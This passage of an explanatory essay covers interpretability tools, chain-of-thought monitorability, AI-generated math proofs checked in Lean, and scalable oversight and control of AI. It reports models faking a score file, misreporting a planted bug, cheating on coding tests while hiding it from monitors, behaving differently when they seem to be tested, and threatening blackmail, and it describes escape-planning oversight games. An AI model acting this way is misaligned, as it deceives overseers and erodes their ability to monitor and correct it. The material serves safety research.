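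With the strongest J-space patterns removed entirely, the model still wrote fluently and did about as well on multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. Most features that sparse autoencoders find lie outside the J-space and mainly concern grammar and bookkeeping. The unread part is therefore less mysterious than its size suggests, although nobody has checked all of it.

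The lens has other limits. It can only show concepts that have a single-word name in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions that try to hijack an AI) appears as two unrelated words. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise. Sometimes the top words make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether they are an error or something real that they fail to recognise. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to fix the vocabulary problem by scoring whole phrases against the activation.

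### Catching a model out

The readouts can reveal things that a model doesn't write. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The test is meant to tempt models into blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never attempted it. However, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests.

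Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses this result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He points out that suppressing the pattern for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and that what a model writes early in a reply affects what it does later. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

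Even when a readout is accurate, people have to interpret it. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared at the sentence where it decided to make the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intent to make the fake data look plausible. This may be right, but a single word could have other explanations.

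Anthropic was studying its own models, so it helps that Nanda, who works for a competitor, reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, which anyone can download. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the lens gives a rough view of it. He also expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and would use it more to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour than to confirm them. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the lens isn't enough for monitoring. A model can carry out well-practised routines without the J-space, and a harmful habit might become such a routine if training reinforced it often enough.

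Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-space to change a model's behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what to write if somebody interrupted its work and asked it to reflect on its principles, but not on the work itself. Then they gave it transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one, and asked it for a progress report. The training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents the bug as real), although nobody had asked it to reflect. Suppressing the word patterns related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. This is good evidence that the model uses what the lens reads. It also means that training can change the readouts, so a company that trained a model until its readouts looked reassuring would need another way to check whether the model had become safer.

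### Translating activations into English

Natural-language autoencoders describe an activation in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two models. A verbalizer turns an activation into an English description, and a reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the prediction is close to the original activation, so the description has to carry information about that activation.

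Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could use the descriptions did better than those with other tools, and they could succeed even without seeing the data used to misalign the model.

A description can be good enough to recreate an activation without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested for this problem by having a model score competing descriptions of the same activation. The true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The researchers also tested it against fluent descriptions in which they had made one, two or four claims false. It beat those only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So somebody who reads that a model is "planning to delete the log files after the backup" can be fairly sure that the description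 belongs to this activation, but much less sure that details such as the log files are correct.

More training doesn't solve this by itself. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that as training continued, the descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do, but also contained more details that the activation didn't support. The researchers propose training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of on a single best copy. In three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of made-up details.

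### Concepts that no human has

All of these methods end in a label that a person can read. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a model might also use distinctions that don't match any human concept. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign", and define them with three sets:

- M contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses.
- H contains those that people can adequately match to a human concept, so H ⊆ M (everything in H is also in M).
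- X = M \ H contains the rest, which are the xeno-representations.

This claim is stronger than saying that AI may have surprising ideas. A mermaid is a new combination of familiar parts, so anybody who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand it. People could also understand a scientific theory that no human would have thought of, once a machine explained it. But a member of X would still have no adequate translation, even if the model reported everything it could about it.

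The definitions don't establish that X has any members. Pierucci and colleagues try to show that there is plenty of room for some:

1. Call the set of all possible internal states of a network Z. Each state is one complete list of activations.
2. A property is any way of dividing the states into those that have it and those that don't. Every subset of Z is therefore a property.
3. People describe properties in finite strings of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. Anyone could in principle put all the finite strings in a numbered list, so there are no more of them than there are whole numbers.
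4. If Z is infinite, Georg Cantor's theorem shows that it has more subsets than any numbered list could include. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

The argument is valid, but it counts possible properties rather than the ones a model uses. Most subsets of Z are arbitrary, such as a set of 5,000 states that have nothing in common except being in that set. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this. They reserve the word "representation" for a pattern that reliably tracks something and takes part in the model's computation, and they say that only experiments can show which representations lie outside human concepts.

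Real networks also have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. If there are N states, there are 2^N properties, and each can be described by a finite list of the states that belong to it. The claim then becomes that most properties have no short description. A toy network with ten on/off units has 1,024 states and so 2^1,024 properties, or about 1.8 × 10^308. Writing out a property in full takes 1,024 binary digits, one for each state, and fewer than one property in a thousand has a description that is more than ten digits shorter. Yampolskiy used the same kind of counting for explanations. A row of ten light switches also has 2^1,024 properties, so the count alone is not evidence that a network has alien concepts.

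The counting argument even gives a reason to think that the properties a model uses are a tiny and fairly orderly selection of all possible properties. A network's parameters and input determine what it computes, so each distinction it uses has a description no longer than the list of parameters plus a short note on where to look. For a large network, that description could take many lifetimes to read, but it is vastly shorter than the one a typical property would need. Cardinality has no bearing on whether people can put such a description into concepts they understand.

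### Would anyone notice?

Pierucci and colleagues argue more convincingly that interpretability tools, as usually built, will mostly find human concepts whether or not a model contains anything else. Interpretability research keeps finding familiar things inside models, such as refusal, sentiment, place names and grammar. This is partly to be expected, because models learn mainly from human writing. But researchers also usually start with a human concept and look for a match. When a method doesn't require a concept at the start, they still tend to judge it by whether people can label the results.

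*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports that the two models in a natural-language autoencoder, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, begin by training on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation. This is partly to stop the verbalizer from drifting into a code that the reconstructor can use but people can't read. The choice is sensible, but it means that an activation with no good English description will get an English description anyway. The Jacobian lens is similar because its output is also limited to words.

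To get around this, Pierucci and colleagues suggest labelling patterns last. Researchers would look for a pattern that recurs across many texts, strengthen or suppress it, and compare the effects with those of random patterns of the same size. They would need to choose the measurement on one set of data and test it on another, because searching through enough patterns and outcomes will turn up a striking coincidence. Then they would try to label the pattern. It would be a candidate for X if its effects were stable but every label they tried fitted badly.

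Engineers could use such a pattern even if it had no name. If strengthening pattern 4,071 reliably made a model delete files, they could watch for that pattern and suppress it. Monitors that check only for "deception" or "power-seeking" might miss it.

The last step is the weak point, because a pattern with no good label may just be one nobody has labelled well yet. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a broken promise in a story, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch in a computer program. They note that "expectation violation" only roughly covers these cases. But the term is good enough for a reader to see the resemblance, and people who worked with the feature for a year might develop a better one.

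People have already learned concepts from a machine in this way. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted patterns of play from the chess program AlphaZero that were unfamiliar from human games, and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. H can therefore grow as people learn, so a distinction that is in X this year may not be next year. Pierucci and colleagues offer a way to search for xeno-representations but no confirmed example. The unreadable words that sometimes top the Jacobian lens's list are a natural place to start, but noise would look much the same.

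### The reasoning that models write down

For several years, the easiest way to follow a model's reasoning has been to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next word. On a hard problem, it can write down a partial result and use it for the next step. Nanda thinks this is why chains of thought are so useful for monitoring, since the hardest tasks put the most pressure on a model to write out its steps. The J-space experiments support this. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Claude's performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly.

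However, a model's written reasoning may not be complete or accurate. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions along with worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to pick (A), and justified it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

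Models' explanations of their own methods can be wrong in the same way. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work at Anthropic, which found that Claude adds two numbers by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. People also explain themselves wrongly, as the patients with divided brains did.

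A monitor only has to notice when something is wrong, so it can work from an imperfect record, and models' chains of thought have often shown misbehaviour surprisingly plainly. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading the stronger model's chain of thought, which sometimes included remarks such as "let's hack". This worked much better than looking only at what the model did. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing such remarks, it learned to leave them out and often went on cheating.

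This result was one reason for a position paper that Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 researchers from rival companies, universities and non-profits published that July. They called chain-of-thought monitorability (how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing) a new but fragile opportunity for safety, and warned that it could disappear. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep a model's written reasoning readable. Training that reasoning to look good could make it misleading. New kinds of models might reason in their activations and write nothing down. They wanted companies to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

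### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that chains of thought had become less reliable for monitoring models of this class. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the fullest explanation that month in his essay *An Alien Mind*. He writes that OpenAI has invested heavily in this kind of monitoring and still considers it critical, but that its evaluations show the company's ability to rely on it "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes.

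The models now do much of their work while exchanging messages with people, tools and other AI systems. OpenAI has tried not to train the models' private reasoning, so that they have no incentive to make that reasoning look good. It has to train the messages, because people read and act on them. When a model mixes reasoning and messages together, training the messages also affects the reasoning.

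Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, at manipulating it, and at solving harder problems without writing anything down. The last of these comes with ordinary progress and doesn't require any attempt at concealment. A model that can do six steps silently where its predecessor could do three needs fewer notes, which leaves a monitor less to read. Nanda expected something similar, writing that he doesn't think chain-of-thought monitoring will work forever.

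As Pierucci and colleagues point out, Pachocki uses the "alien" in the title to describe how these systems came about and their unusual mix of abilities, not concepts that people can't have. He writes that machine intelligence can't be compared with human intelligence on a single scale, and that a system can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything. As models overtake people in more areas, it gets harder to tell exactly how capable they are. Researchers could fail to understand what a system can do even if they could name every feature inside it.

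Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to do what somebody has asked, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to broad principles when the instructions are unclear, the situation is unfamiliar or nobody is supervising it. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, and the main difficulty is whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. He says that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had extracted hidden test answers. That may be true of its behaviour in tests, but the claim becomes harder to verify as OpenAI becomes less able to see the reasoning behind that behaviour, because a model can produce the same results by holding to a principle or by recognising the test.

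Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he calls for international coordination and shared safety standards that outside bodies enforce. This part of the essay deserves to be taken seriously, since a chief scientist has little to gain from announcing that his company's best monitoring tool is getting worse. OpenAI's own plans are harder to reconcile with it. He writes that the company is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and he hopes automated researchers will do much of the alignment work.

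Pachocki doesn't think monitorability will inevitably be lost. He wants to study how different kinds of training affect the written reasoning, and to combine that reasoning with monitors that read a model's activations directly. The two sources could partly fill each other's gaps, since the J-space contains some of the steps that a model doesn't write down. Nanda thinks tools for reading activations would be even more valuable if future models did their long reasoning in activations instead of words. But he warns that the tools might stop working on such models. Today's methods depend on activations lining up with human language, and after long training on wordless reasoning, there might be little to keep them lined up.

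## Checking and controlling what people do not understand

People take paracetamol without being able to explain how it works, because they can check whether the fever came down. They might use an incomprehensible AI in the same way, by ignoring its reasoning and testing its answers. Such tests would matter more if models' written reasoning becomes less useful to monitors, as OpenAI expects.

Some answers are easy to test even when they are extremely hard to find. In February 2020, researchers announced the two prime factors of RSA-250, a number with 250 digits. Finding them took computing time equivalent to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Checking them takes a laptop well under a second, because it only has to multiply them. If an AI produced factors like these without explaining its method, the multiplication would be just as convincing.

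A policy proposal is much harder to check. In 1996 California began limiting classes for its youngest pupils to 20, after an experiment in Tennessee had found that children learned more in small classes. Schools had to hire thousands of teachers quickly, many of them without full qualifications. Because nearly every school made the change at about the same time, researchers had few children in large classes for comparison, and years later they still couldn't say how much the policy had helped. An AI's plan for schools would be hard to check for the same reasons. People would also have to agree on what the plan should achieve, since a policy can raise test scores while making children miserable.

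Mathematical proofs fall between these cases. Anyone with enough training can in principle check a proof line by line, but a proof may be a thousand pages long. In 2026 AI systems began producing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them, so mathematics is now a good test of how far checking can replace understanding.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results, and an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases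 for another 27%. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems.

Mathematicians often spend months or years on one major proof before they accept it, so they couldn't referee OpenAI's release of 722 papers in the usual way. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results went out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

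For many of the others, OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results have formal proofs, while Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, counts papers instead of results and finds that around 45% have some Lean code.

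### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean checks an argument in steps so small that a computer can verify each one mechanically. Take the claim that two even numbers always add up to an even number. The author of a Lean proof first defines "even" as "twice some whole number" and states the claim in those terms. The author then writes that if a = 2m and b = 2n,

a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

which is again twice a whole number. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and results that have already passed. It rejects the proof if a single step fails.

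Checking a proof with Lean's kernel has an advantage over relying on a chatbot's fluent explanation, because good phrasing won't get a false step past the kernel. But the kernel is a program and can have bugs. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a fault that could let a false statement through, and there may be others. Lean also lets authors leave a gap and mark it "sorry", or add their own assumptions, so readers have to check that a finished proof does neither.

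A bigger problem is that the formal statement may not match what people meant. In Lean, the counting numbers start at 0, so by convention 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose somebody enters a firm's income and costs as counting numbers and asks for a proof that income minus costs is never negative. The proof takes one line, and the kernel accepts it. The verified result then seems to mean that no firm has ever made a loss. Every step of the proof is correct, so finding the mistake requires knowing both what a loss is and how Lean subtracts.

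Real projects have gone wrong in similar ways. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how one team then asked an automated system to write the disproof in Lean. Lean's libraries lacked some of the necessary number theory, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Another team finished a version, but it assumed the two deepest results without proving them.

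Even if both the statement and the formal proof are right, the paper that comes with them may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) tested this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

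Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in a much more important case. In September OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in a finite time. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. At another point the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say the paper still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI replies in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

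Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully into Lean is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. This claim is about all possible texts, just as Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, so it leaves open whether a careful team could translate a particular paper.

### What mathematicians have confirmed

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the cause was a sign error, and that the company revised 14 other manuscripts. The error broke an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, as Xena points out, and Lean's kernel catches this kind of error. The three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is low, because people had barely begun to check the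 rest.

The results with Lean proofs are better supported, but not settled. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena wrote that the necessary tests still hadn't been done systematically. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

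OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that implies a limit on how fast programs can solve certain logic puzzles. Two of the people who proposed the conjecture, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are examining the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports their warning that taking part doesn't mean they certify the result.

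Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians wanted a proof that it is well defined without any approximations. OpenAI gave its model's proof to a committee of five physicists, who declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. The physicists said "we do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written proof, but they accepted the theorem because a machine had checked the steps and they had checked the statement.

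In the committee's later account, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to formulate stronger tests, which the submission passed.

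Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, still thinks OpenAI claimed too much. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points to the official description of the prize problem, which excludes "weak existence" unless other techniques establish more about the result. Weak existence means, roughly, showing that a series of approximations must settle on something without showing that it has the properties the theory needs. Woit says this is what OpenAI has. Running the kernel again wouldn't settle his objection, because he isn't alleging a faulty step in the million lines. People who know what the theory's existence requires will have to decide whether he is right.

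Other recent formal proofs have been easier to accept. In September Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. Quanta Magazine reports that experts concluded the translation had worked. The theorem is short: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A person can confirm that the Lean statement matches it without reading the 13 million lines. The Yang–Mills statement depends on long definitions that only specialists can judge. People can therefore check a result without following its proof, as long as somebody understands the claim.

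### What a certificate does not teach

Mathematicians also learn little from a Lean certificate about why a theorem is true. They want to know this because they can often use the reason to solve other problems. At a Royal Society meeting in October, mathematicians complained that AI companies had flooded the field with papers that Hindustan Times described as "almost impenetrable to human minds".

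Park's political argument is that a country that buys proofs but stops training mathematicians will lose the ability to question what it has bought, because "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." The Erdős result is Park's main example. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the same day, in which they verified the model's argument and discussed, simplified and improved it so that other people could use it. Without people like them, the disproof would still have been correct, but nobody could have built on it.

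Park also recalls a small neural network that learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers examined the network and found that it turned addition into rotation around a circle. They could recognise this only because they already knew the mathematics of waves and rotations. If the same is true of larger models, people who don't study mathematics will discover less about how they work.

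Some of Park's evidence is about money, such as Harvard cutting its intake of doctoral students in mathematics by more than half. This is worrying, but it doesn't show how many mathematicians a country needs to check its machines. Someone could also object that AI will train the next generation better than universities do. Park answers that mathematical judgment comes from years of practice under people who have it, and that nobody would attempt heart surgery after only watching videos.

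The article's most practical proposal is to require AI systems used for consequential reasoning to state the claims their decisions depend on in a form a machine can check. For example, a hospital's AI might prove that a dose is below the limit for the patient's weight. But no proof could establish that the patient should have the drug, because that also depends on what she values. Park accepts that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer a badly specified question. The proposal would therefore help most with decisions that people can already define precisely.

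### Learning from a stronger player

People can sometimes learn from a system that outperforms them, as four chess grandmasters did from AlphaZero in a study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it played better than any person. The researchers compared its internal activity on lines of play it preferred with that on lines it rejected, and looked for patterns that separated the two.

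Most patterns of this kind would be either familiar or useless to a person, so the researchers kept those that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that a second neural network could learn from examples. The grandmasters first looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated these patterns. They then saw AlphaZero's choices for those positions and tried new positions of the same kinds. The researchers measured how much each player improved from the first round to the last.

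The sample of four grandmasters was very small, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up. The researchers had also discarded the patterns that were hardest to teach. The grandmasters learned from moves rather than explanations, so a player may come to feel that a quiet pawn move is right without being able to say why, which would give her a skill but only partial understanding.

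The people who learned these patterns were also some of the best chess players in the world, and a chessboard has only 64 squares. A civil servant might not be able to learn an AI's unfamiliar ideas about tax policy in time to approve a budget.

### Overseers that are weaker than the system

When people can't learn what a system knows, they might still supervise it with help from other AI systems. Scalable oversight is the name for methods by which weaker overseers judge the work of a more capable system. How well it works should depend on how much weaker the overseers are, and chess offers a way to measure that. Players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and the expected score of the weaker player is

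1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings and a draw counts as half a win. With no gap the formula gives 50%. At 400 points it gives 1/11, or about 9%, and at 800 points about 1%.

Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT applied this idea to AI in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it. They then estimated how well each side's play improved with a model's general ability, which they also expressed as an Elo rating. These are their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger:

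| Game | What happens | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | An honest and a dishonest model argue in front of a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Players talk to one another to find a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | One model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | One model plans an escape from human control and another plans the defence | 9.4% |

The spread in results across the games shows that the task matters as much as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model. Debate may do better because it is easier to argue for something true than for something false, while in the other games the overseer has to find something that a stronger model has hidden.

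These figures already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Whether nesting helps depends on the game. Suppose the overseer's job is easier than the cheat's, giving the overseer a 400-point advantage. Against a system 400 points stronger, the advantages cancel out and the overseer succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each overseer faces a gap of 200 points and succeeds about 76% of the time, so both succeed about 58% of the time. With four steps, the success rate falls to 52% because there are more steps that can fail. If the overseer's job isn't easier at all, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time.

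These are toy games, so the table is not a forecast. The models were told to play a part, within fixed rules and over a short time. In practice, human overseers can delay a decision, search old records, run the system again, or read its internal activity. A real system might also have options that the games leave out, such as behaving well for months until it has a good opportunity to act. Nobody knows how many Elo points would separate people from a superintelligence, or whether the trends continue that far.

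The games also treat each attempt separately, but the danger depends heavily on whether people can recover from a missed attempt. If attempts are independent, an overseer that catches 13.5% of them, as in Mafia, has about a 77% chance of catching at least one of ten, after which people could shut the system down. But if one missed attempt is enough to cause a permanent disaster, even the overseer that catches 51.7% has only about one chance in 700 of stopping all ten.

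### The argument that full control is impossible

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that no method will ever give people full control of an advanced AI. Yampolskiy points out that computer scientists like to establish that a problem is solvable before they spend years on it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because people who could control that could also control anything weaker, and because they may get only one attempt.

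Yampolskiy divides the possible control methods into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet, fitting an off switch or setting up tripwires that detect forbidden actions. He considers this a temporary measure at best. Motivational control means designing the system so that it doesn't seek to cause harm, and engineers would probably have to build this in before release. He argues that they couldn't be sure they had succeeded, partly because they couldn't explain or predict the system's decisions.

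Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. An aligned car works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a service station. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for him. With each step, the passenger benefits more from the car's intelligence but has less say. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have full control and full safety at once.

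This trade-off is real, though people can often divide control sensibly. A taxi passenger chooses the destination and leaves the lane changes to the driver. Another of Yampolskiy's arguments is much weaker. He concludes that nobody can fully control an AI because it can't follow an order to disobey. But soldiers and dogs can't follow that order either, and armies can function without giving contradictory orders.

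The lack of a proof that control is possible does not make it impossible. Yampolskiy fairly quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of. He can still reasonably claim that nobody can promise 100% safety. He thinks this settles the matter, because even a small chance of failure is too much when humanity's existence is at stake.

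Even a small yearly chance of permanently losing control adds up. If it were 0.1% every year, it would come to almost 10% over a century. At 1% a year, it would be about 63%. But if the chance began at 1% and people learned enough to halve it every year, the total would never go above 2%. So the case for partial control depends on whether people's methods of control improve faster than the systems do.

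### Managing experts and institutions

People already manage others whose work they can't follow. A hospital director may know nothing about brain surgery, but she can require surgeons to pass examinations, compare their patients' survival rates and make sure that no surgeon rules on complaints against themselves. Surgeons also have an incentive to do good work because they want to keep their licences and reputations. These tests, limits and incentives don't give the director full control, and patients sometimes die as a result, but most people still want hospitals. If imperfect control is good enough for surgeons, banks and armies, it could also be good enough for AI.

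This kind of control depends on records kept by someone other than the person being checked, as the collapse of Barings, a London bank, shows. Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, bankrupted it in 1995 by losing £827 million. His managers in London didn't understand how he made the large profits he was reporting. They wouldn't have needed to if someone else had been recording his trades. But Leeson also ran the office that recorded them, so he could hide his losses for years.

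With advanced AI, it would be hard to keep doing the work separate from checking it. One surgeon can judge another because they have similar training and ability, but if an AI is better than every human expert, only another AI may be able to judge its work in detail, and that AI may have the same blind spots. Formal proofs are so useful partly because the kernel, the program that checks them, is simple and doesn't have those blind spots. Few other kinds of work have a checker like that.

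Tests can fail even when the thing being tested isn't intelligent. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Making a test look like ordinary use is harder with AI, because the system may pick up on small clues in the text, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done with the staged blackmail test.

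Incentives are even less certain. The threat of losing her licence deters a surgeon from harming patients because she wants to keep working. A company can threaten an AI system with deletion, but the threat will affect its behaviour only if training has disposed it to avoid being deleted. That disposition is dangerous, because a system that avoids deletion might also resist being switched off.

Institutions also survive partly because they can learn from their failures. After Barings collapsed, another bank bought what was left for £1, and regulators drew lessons from the collapse. People manage experts by correcting mistakes after they happen, which works poorly when a mistake would take away their ability to correct the next one. Partial control therefore looks reasonable for an AI that recommends medicines to a doctor, but much less reasonable for one that runs the company training its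 successor.

Someone still has to decide when the arrangements for checking and controlling an AI are good enough, and that person needs to understand them even if nobody understands the AI. Engineers traditionally write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to use. Writing a good one used to be a sign that they understood the system, but an AI can now write a coherent safety case that no one at the company could defend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-written documents are making a good safety case a less reliable sign of understanding.

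Barrett and colleagues propose testing the people who decide whether to approve an AI system. Before approving it, they would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers worked through the method for an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They found that asking what the decision-maker needed to understand led to changes in the system. They haven't yet given the tests to anyone, so it isn't known whether busy executives would pass them, or what a company would do if they didn't.

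## Sudden disempowerment and how much superiority it would take

If people's checks on AI failed, the fastest way to lose control would be sudden disempowerment, in which AI systems seize power within a short time. They might be able to do this without being all-knowing and all-powerful like a god, which no machine could be.

### What nobody can know

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the state of the whole universe and could calculate its entire future. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that even a mind with unlimited computing power couldn't do this. Many systems are chaotic, so any error in measuring them grows exponentially. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess based on historical averages for that place.

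Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. After t days, an initial error e has grown to

e × 2^(t/2)

If a superintelligence measured the atmosphere a million times more precisely than people do, the starting error e would be a million times smaller. A million is about 2^20, so after twenty doublings, which take 40 days, the error would be as large as the one people start with. Another million-fold improvement would add another 40 days. To forecast a full year further ahead, the machine would need measurements about 10^55 times more precise, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. The real gain would be smaller, because small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones.

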